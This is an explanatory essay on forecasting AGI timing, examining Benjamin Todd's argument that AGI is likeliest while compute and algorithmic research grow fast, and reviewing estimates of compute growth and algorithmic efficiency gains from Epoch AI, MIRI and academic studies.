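# AGI timing and the growth of compute and algorithmic research

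## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Nobody knows whether or when developers will build it, and forecasts range from a few years to several decades ahead. Some forecasters poll experts. Others extend trends in test scores or AI companies' revenue, or study the inputs that produce those trends. The two main inputs are compute (the calculations computers carry out to develop and run AI) and research into better algorithms (the methods those computers follow). According to one argument, AGI is most likely to arrive while both inputs are growing fast, and the chance of it arriving in any given year drops if their growth slows before then.

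### Todd's argument

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (published in March 2025, updated in October 2026), Benjamin Todd argues that powerful AI is most likely to appear "when the compute and labour used to improve AIs is growing most dramatically". By labour he means the people who do the research. He thinks it is natural, but probably wrong, to assume that because we do not know when AGI will come, it is about as likely to come in the next five years as in the five after that. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and urges its readers to work on risks from AI, and he describes himself as a non-expert on the technology.

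Todd estimates that the total compute available for training and running AI is currently tripling each year. The research workforce is also growing quickly. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, though not all of them do research. The two kinds of growth reinforce each other. With three times the compute, a company can run three times as many copies of a model, and also train a better model using what its researchers have learned in the meantime.

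Todd argues that neither input can keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030. Chip production and electricity supply limit compute. Each algorithmic discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce, drawn from a finite pool of talent. He expects compute growth to start slowing after 2028, possibly to about 50% a year, and workforce growth to start slowing in the early 2030s. Slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic research by allowing fewer new experiments. Todd estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if compute growth fell to 50% a year, and perhaps five to seven if workforce growth also slowed sharply.

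The result is what Todd calls a race. AI has to bring in enough revenue to pay for the next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and it has to take over some of the algorithmic research before companies run out of people to hire. Progress continues or speeds up if AI does both, and slows otherwise. Todd expects the outcome to become clear around 2028–2032. The two outcomes differ less sharply than this suggests, because he expects any slowdown to be gradual and grants that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might pay for the missing chip factories and power plants.

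Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reached the same view in a post on his own timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He summarizes it as "this decade or bust", but immediately clarifies that he means a lower probability per year after 2030. Patel is more doubtful than Todd about the near term. He thinks current models lack the human ability to keep learning on the job, and he gives even odds that AI will acquire it by 2032, which is after he expects compute growth to run out. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is more likely in any given year before the slowdown than after it, and still disagree about the most likely date.

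Todd attaches rough odds to three scenarios, on the condition that no major pause in AI development intervenes:

- **Fast (40%).** AI with transformative effects on society arrives within the next few years, perhaps as early as next year.
- **Medium (30%).** It has not arrived by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but developers are close enough by then to get there before 2036.
- **Other, including long (30%).** In the long scenario AI becomes very good at clearly defined tasks but cannot do ill-defined work that runs over months or years, and the world looks fairly normal for decades.

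He warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The probability of the fast scenario could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 65%, which is too wide a range to establish even that it is the most likely of the three. The figures do still illustrate the claim. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, its probability averages about 12 percentage points per year, compared with about 5 for the medium scenario. Some of that drop would occur even without a slowdown, because AGI can first arrive in 2033 only if it has not arrived earlier.

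### Compute, algorithms and orders of magnitude

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations. A developer feeds data through a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next output. The developer repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. With more compute, a developer can use more parameters and more data.

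Companies also use compute to run experiments and to serve finished models to customers, so readers need to know which compute a growth figure covers. Todd gives a growth rate of 3x a year for total compute and more than 4x for the compute used to train a leading model. Both can be right, because developers have been using a growing share of the total for training runs.

An algorithmic improvement gets the same result with less calculation. For example, finding a name in a printed telephone directory with a million entries takes half a million checks on average if you read from the first page. It takes about 20 if you open the book in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat with what remains. AI researchers look for similar savings in training. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, or roughly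 threefold a year. It multiplies this rate by the growth of training compute to get the growth of "effective" compute.

Some new methods improve what models can do as well as saving compute. Before 2023, attempts to train language models to reason in long chains of steps mostly failed, because an error in one step spoiled the rest. In 2024 OpenAI made it work with reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the model towards whatever produced a correct answer. The resulting model, o1, scored 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. Todd estimates that a new source of progress like this has appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental one about once a decade. He expects more of them for as long as the computing power and talent devoted to AI keep rising.

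An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Todd estimates that a training run possible by around 2028 would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as GPT-4, or three orders of magnitude more. Forecasters count in tenfold steps because each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a fairly steady gain in performance across many tests. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 has improved performance about as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second step adds ten times as much compute.

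### Why definitions of AGI differ

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different events. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups definitions of AGI by what they count as achieving it. Some count performance on tasks, while economic definitions count the replacement of paid labour. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" classes frontier language models as "Emerging AGI" and reserves the usual meaning of AGI for a higher level, "Competent AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they assess with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give to people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system picks up skills on unfamiliar tasks.

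Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under each kind of definition, the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the definition based on task performance and failed under the ladder, the psychological tests and the measure of skill learning. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and AI has advanced a good deal since 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the fact that they differ.

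The choice also changes the date, sometimes by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which the median expert expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116.

Some critics reject the human standard altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes that human cognition is general in any meaningful way, objects that definitions confined to cognitive tasks leave out physical ones such as walking, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "general", but it matters less for a forecast, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence if it has a threshold that observers could recognise when AI crosses it.

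Todd's threshold changes during his argument. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is slightly stricter than doing them at least as well. But his odds are for AI with transformative effects, and when he says the yearly probability falls after 2028–2032, he means the probability of AI that can contribute to AI research. Read loosely, that last condition has already been met, since Todd reports OpenAI's statement that its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. His argument only works if the contribution is large enough to keep progress going once chip supply and hiring slow down.

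These milestones may be years apart. Todd cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which expects an "automated coder" around 2027–2030 and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. A forecast that combines the date of one milestone with the probability of another is meaningless.

### Level, growth rate and change in growth rate

The claim is about how fast the inputs grow, not how large they are or whether their growth is speeding up. An input's level is how much of it there is, and its growth rate is the factor by which it multiplies in a year. The growth rate changes when that factor rises or falls. The table shows an imaginary stock of compute that grows 4x a year until year 3 and then 1.5x a year, the slower rate that Todd considers possible.

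| Year | Level at year's end | Growth rate | Change in growth rate | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | |
| 1 | 4 | 4x | none | 0.60 |
| 2 | 16 | 4x | none | 0.60 |
| 3 | 64 | 4x | none | 0.60 |
| 4 | 96 | 1.5x | falls from 4x to 1.5x | 0.18 |
| 5 | 144 | 1.5x | none | 0.18 |
| 6 | 216 | 1.5x | none | 0.18 |

The level of compute rises every year. It is more than three times as high at the end of year 6 as at the end of year 3, and year 6 adds more compute than year 3 did, 72 units against 48. By level alone, year 6 would offer the best chance of AGI so far, but the orders of magnitude gained, shown in the last column, support the opposite conclusion. Years 4 to 6 together gain 0.53 orders of magnitude, less than year 1 alone. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at 4x a year and more than five and a half years at 1.5x.

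The claim therefore depends on the growth rate. If AGI requires an unknown amount of compute and algorithmic skill that could lie anywhere on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, then AGI is more likely to arrive in a year when growth covers more of that scale. Growth does not have to accelerate, since steady 4x growth covers the same distance every year. The change in year 4 matters because it ends the favourable period.

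Someone could still argue that the level of compute and research effort matters more than its growth rate. If AGI depends on a single missing insight, perhaps the on-the-job learning that Dwarkesh Podcast identifies as the gap, then every researcher and every experiment might have a small chance of finding it. Year 6 has more compute for experiments than year 3, and probably no fewer researchers, so the chance of success in that year would be higher even if growth had slowed. Todd would presumably reply that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so keeping the same pace takes more effort. That is plausible for steady improvements, but it is much less clear that it applies to one particular insight whose difficulty nobody knows.

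To turn the claim into a forecast, forecasters measure how fast compute is growing and how fast algorithms are improving, combine the two rates, and estimate when the combined growth will slow. They then assume how much of this growth AGI requires, and use that assumption to estimate the probability of AGI for each year. They adjust the result for AI that does part of the AI research, and check the method against what has already happened.

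## Measuring how fast compute is growing

Estimates of how fast AI compute is growing range from about 2.5x to 5x a year, mostly because they measure different quantities. The table lists four of these quantities, with growth rates from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

| Series | Question it answers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | How large a model can developers train? | About 5x a year since 2020 |
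| One developer's research compute | How many experiments can its researchers run? | No regular series |
| Chips sold per quarter | How fast is the industry adding capacity? | About 2.5x a year since 2024 |
| Installed stock of chips | How much AI work can the world do at once? | About 3x in 2025 |

Confusing these series leads to large errors. Over three years, growth of 5x a year multiplies a quantity by 125, and growth of 2.5x multiplies it by about 16. Someone who applied the rate for training runs to chip sales would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of eight.

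### Training compute

In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd breaks the growth of training compute into three factors. Each year, spending has risen 2.5x, the processing power of chips has improved 1.3x, and chips have become better suited to AI work, which adds another 1.3x. Much of the third gain comes from storing each number with fewer digits, which lets chips calculate faster with a loss of precision that AI training tolerates. Multiplying the three factors gives growth of about 4.2x a year. This total is less certain because Todd extrapolated the third factor instead of measuring it.

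Epoch AI used different factors, measured on the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69x, and the length of a run 1.53x. It estimated each rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time and converting the slope into a yearly factor. It repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the result depended on which models were included. The three rates multiply to about 3.6x, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2x, with an 80% range of 3.7x to 4.6x. The two differ because some models lack data on one or more factors. Among models with data on all three, their product grew 4.3x a year, which is not significantly different from the direct fit.

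Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.53, whose natural logarithm is 0.43. The three logarithms add up to 1.29, so longer runs account for about a third of the growth.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, but its own figures imply a smaller share for that period. It puts growth at 4.8x a year for training compute and about 1.4x a year for run length, which makes the share roughly a fifth. It also calculates that compute would have grown 3.2x a year if each run had kept its hardware but lasted exactly one year, which leaves about a quarter of the growth for longer runs. The share matters because runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely.

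Todd's 4.2x already includes the effect of longer runs. Using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so a longer run appears in his figures as higher spending. Epoch AI measured growth in chip numbers and in run length, and the two multiply to 2.6x a year, close to Todd's 2.5x for spending. Multiplying 4.2x by another 1.4x for longer runs would count them twice.

The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. Its analysis of data up to May 2024 found growth of about 4x a year for the largest models of any kind since 2018 and about 5x for the largest language models since mid-2020. Training compute for notable language models as a whole had grown by as much as 9x a year since 2017, but much of that was catching up, because language models started out smaller than the largest systems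 in other fields. Catch-up growth ends when the gap closes, so it is a poor guide to the future. For a forecast, 4x a year is a reasonable working estimate for training compute, and 5x is a reasonable high estimate.

Both figures rest mainly on models from before the middle of 2025. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 25 times as much as GPT-4 used 28 months earlier, or growth of about 4x a year. If the trend continued, the largest run of mid-2026 used between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders can't easily check this because few or no public estimates exist for 2026's closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

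The newest flagship model may not be the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Developers had found they could gain more from reinforcement learning than from a bigger initial training run, known as pretraining. Todd reports that reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now accounts for most of it. An estimate that covers only pretraining would therefore miss more than half of the total.

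Without direct figures, people sometimes infer a model's compute from its performance. Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos scored well above the trend on a combination of tests, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. This may well be right, but a forecaster can't then use Mythos as evidence that more compute improves performance, because the compute estimate already depends on that assumption.

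The size of data centres is a better check, because it doesn't depend on how well the models perform. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. If training runs also continued to lengthen by 1.4x a year, developers could have increased training compute by about 4.6x a year at one site. They can use still more compute by training across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. So growth of 4x to 5x a year was physically possible after mid-2025, although nobody has shown that it happened.

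### Chip sales and the installed stock

Todd estimates that total compute triples each year. Based on Nvidia's annual reports, he estimates that spending on AI chips doubles each year, and he extrapolates that the AI work chips do per dollar grows 1.6x a year. Multiplying these gives 3.2x, which he rounds to 3x. His figure for training compute is 4.2x a year, which implies that the share of total compute going to training runs has been rising by about 30% a year, a trend that can continue only until the share reaches 100%.

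More recent data suggest slightly slower growth. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly 6x, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

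Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It divides Nvidia's reported revenue among types of chip, partly based on what the company tells investors, and uses prices to estimate how many of each were sold. It then converts each type into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, while the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. Where a company's financial quarters don't match the calendar, Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each period and reassigns them to calendar quarters.

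In an earlier edition of the series, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. This is consistent with the newer figure, since one year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages about 3.3x a year. Because the longer average includes the 2023 surge, it is a poor starting point for a forecast that begins now. The years before the surge also support the lower rate. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019.

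Growth over a single quarter is an even less reliable guide. The computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Four such quarters in a row would mean growth of 16x a year. But the number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest came from a switch to a more powerful chip, which can't happen every quarter.

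Sales add to the stock of compute, and the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which means companies added about 13.3 million to an initial 6.7 million. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will grow 2.7x, to 53 million. If additions grow 2.5x again in 2027, the stock will grow 2.6x. The stock's growth rate falls only gradually towards that of sales, so a slowdown in sales shows up late in the stock. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed 2.6x growth in computing capacity over a year, which fits this pattern. A working figure of 2.5x to 3x a year for total compute therefore fits recent data better than Todd's 3.2x.

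These figures include chips that are not yet running, because installation takes weeks or months after delivery. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six months. The series also does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while the stock grows so quickly.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on a user's behalf, grew 4.6x in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The number of agents that companies can run may therefore be growing considerably faster than computing power measured in H100-equivalents. This matters for forecasts in which AI agents do the research, but it is not evidence that training runs grew any faster.

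### Capital spending

Spending figures appear sooner than chip estimates because listed companies report them every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the large cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected spending for the whole year at nearly $700 billion. Over the longer term, their spending has grown by about 70% a year. The first-quarter increase is equivalent to about 52% a year, but one quarter is too short to establish a slowdown.

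Spending and compute grow at different rates. Some of the money pays for leases on buildings, power contracts and maintenance, as Axios points out, and companies pay for some capacity long before it is ready. But each dollar also buys more computing power every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 large systems, finds that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, while the cost of their hardware grew 1.9x a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.3x a year.

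At that rate, a 70% rise in spending would buy about 2.2x as much new compute. But in 2025, when the cloud companies' spending rose by about 70%, companies installed 2.7x as much new compute as in 2024. Chips may have improved faster than 1.3x per dollar, as Todd's 1.6x implies, the cloud companies may have put a larger share of their budgets into chips, or other buyers may have increased their spending faster. We can't tell which from capital spending alone, so chip sales are the better measure where data on both exist.

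When rental prices rise, spending grows faster than compute for companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. A company that tripled its spending at those prices would get only about 2.3 times as many chip-hours.

How well a company uses its chips also affects how much calculation it gets for its money. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu convert between the two with a simple formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026):

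cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10% utilisation, the same run costs $56 million. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and considerably less for reinforcement learning, so as developers shift towards reinforcement learning, their spending on training can rise faster than their training compute.

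### Research compute and individual companies

Research compute is the hardest of the four series to measure because companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute. It matters for algorithmic progress because researchers need it to test ideas. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, final training runs took a share of about 23% (MiniMax) and 12% (Z.ai) of research and development compute spending.

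These are shares of spending. Experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat lower, because failed jobs and waiting time tend to make them use chips less efficiently than final runs. Even so, the compute used to train a company's largest model is a poor proxy for the compute available to its researchers. GPT-5 could be a smaller run than GPT-4.5 in a year when OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold.

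That total is unusually well documented because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical power roughly tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after giving more to research and development in 2024. Compute for research and development must therefore have grown more slowly than the total in 2025, though nobody outside the company knows by how much.

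OpenAI's record is clear, but it may overstate growth in the industry as a whole. OpenAI had only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. The world's stock would reach 320 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it quadrupled each year as OpenAI's did, but about 137 million if chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year.

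Companies also rent capacity from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the deal gave it roughly a quarter more compute without adding to the world's supply.

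## Measuring how fast algorithms are improving

Algorithmic progress has no unit of its own, so researchers measure an improvement by the compute it saves. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method reaches a test score with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one reaches it with 10²⁴, the gain is 3x. A developer can use the new method to reach the same score with less compute, or use the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a better model. That model should match one trained with the old method on 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only if the gain is still 3x at the larger scale.

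Central estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2x to 60x. Compounded over three years, these rates would make the same compute go 8 to 216,000 times further. Poor data explains part of this range. The rest comes from which models researchers compare, how much compute those models used, and whether the estimate includes post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning).

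### Growth in researchers and experiments

The compute-equivalent gain measures the output of research. The inputs are researchers' time and the compute they use for experiments, and economists relate inputs to output with an equation for the production of ideas. Both matter to a forecast, because efficiency could keep growing 3x a year for a long time if a constant workforce can produce that growth, but not if it takes a workforce that doubles every year.

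Nobody publishes a count of the people who work on improving frontier models. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025, or 1.7x to 2x a year depending on when in 2021 the count starts. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in size over the same period, which is at least 1.3x a year, and that the number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, or 1.4x a year. These measures are all imperfect. Headcounts include sales staff and people hired from competitors, while the papers include much research unrelated to frontier models, and the source for their growth dates from 2022. Growth of 1.4x to 2x a year seems reasonable for the research workforce, but there is little basis for a more exact figure.

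Compute for experiments has probably grown faster than the number of researchers. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and research received half of it. Even if research had used all of the company's compute in 2024, the amount it received would still have about doubled. Because both the number of researchers and the compute available to each have grown, it is hard to tell from past data how much researchers and compute each contributed to algorithmic progress.

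### The estimate of 3x a year

The figure that forecasters most often start from comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. The results measure how well each model predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Researchers call the prediction error the loss. It falls as models get larger and train on more data, roughly according to this formula:

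loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. They then looked for the growth rates that best fit the models' actual results. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so gains in effective parameters and effective data multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

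In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). They also tried about 90 variants and pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit. The median hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from 1.6x to more than 250x a year.

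Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000x. Developers increased physical compute about a millionfold over the same period, so compute contributed more than algorithms. But no comparison in the data shows an algorithmic gain of even 10,000x. Observing one directly would require training a model from around 2014 with thousands of times more compute than anyone used at the time.

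The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could seriously distort the result. Suppose teams with little compute publish only when they have found an unusually good method. Their small models will look surprisingly strong, so the fitted formula will give too little weight to compute and too much to algorithms. The error is reversed if the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms.

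Estimates of how much this bias matters differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that correcting for it may reduce estimated progress about tenfold. If that means a total gain of 2,200x instead of 22,000x, the yearly rate falls only from just under 3x to a little over 2x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating and says growth might be up to nine times slower. At the slowest rate, compute requirements would take about six years to halve, a gain of 12% a year.

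Other sources support a figure near 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and researchers' estimate of about 3x, based on the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. These make a rate of 1.12x look unlikely, but they don't firmly establish 3x, since one is a guess and the other is based on prices, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for training.

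### Higher estimates from newer models

Later studies measure what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Leading models soon score close to 100% on any one test, after which the test can't show further progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solved this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, and adjusted the numbers to fit 1,324 actual scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it.

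They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms and data. To isolate compute, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the most capable models, capability also rose by 0.297 points a year that compute could not explain. The yearly gain is the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect:

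gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6x

The estimates range from 1x to 50x. Only three families of models had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20x. The effect of compute is part of an exponent, so a modest error in it changes the estimate greatly. If the yearly improvement stays at 0.297 points, lowering the effect of compute from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the gain from 4.4x to 12x. Ho and Denain's team were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

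MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures for a different quantity, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its researcher Aaron Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score, he identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and used the slope of a line through those models as the rate of progress. The median was 16x a year, and an average using weights he chose himself was 57x.

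The individual slopes varied enormously, with compute requirements falling about 30,000x a year at an index score of 45 and about 2x a year at a score of 50. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew that criticism after Scher removed both and found that the median stayed at 16x while the average fell to 44x. Their forecasts were fairly close. Scher's overall forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and the commenter's forecast for one score worked out to about 13x.

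Even if the 16x figure is right, it is the wrong one for forecasting AGI because it measures catching up to existing capabilities, which is easier than reaching new ones. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone could reach new ones with less compute. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could copy AGI after the first one builds it.

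### Why the gain depends on scale

The result also depends on the level of performance researchers choose as their target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why, using a study that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. If the target is easy, early methods could reach it with a little more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. Algorithms explain almost all the improvement when the target is hard, because early methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

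Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to trace the 22,000x gain to specific inventions. They began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The model was a small transformer, with only 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design. The largest saving in compute, about 1.9x, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers passing between its layers. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters saved 1.7x, and a better way of marking each word's position saved 1.4x. Most of the other changes made little difference.

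Gundlach and colleagues then tested the changes together by comparing a modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach the same loss, whereas multiplying the separate gains had given an estimate of 21.7x. A component often works best with the others designed to go with it, so removing it alone makes it look more valuable than it is. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate total progress.

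Three improvements were hard to test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Including published estimates for them brings the total explained gain to about 76x, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They attribute this to some inventions saving more compute at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. The table applies their fitted curves at two levels of compute.

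| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute a transformer needs for the same loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7x |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 340x |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a gain of about 77x at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and 352x at those used in 2023. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that gain by about 1.9.

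The other gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wastes more compute as scale grows, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales.

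The other changes they counted contribute 2.6x, which brings the total to about 3,360x. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this in logarithmic terms, and the move to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The total works out to about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with 22,000x over the same eleven years, or about 2.5x a year, although the original figure covers a shorter period. The yearly rates are therefore closer together than the totals.

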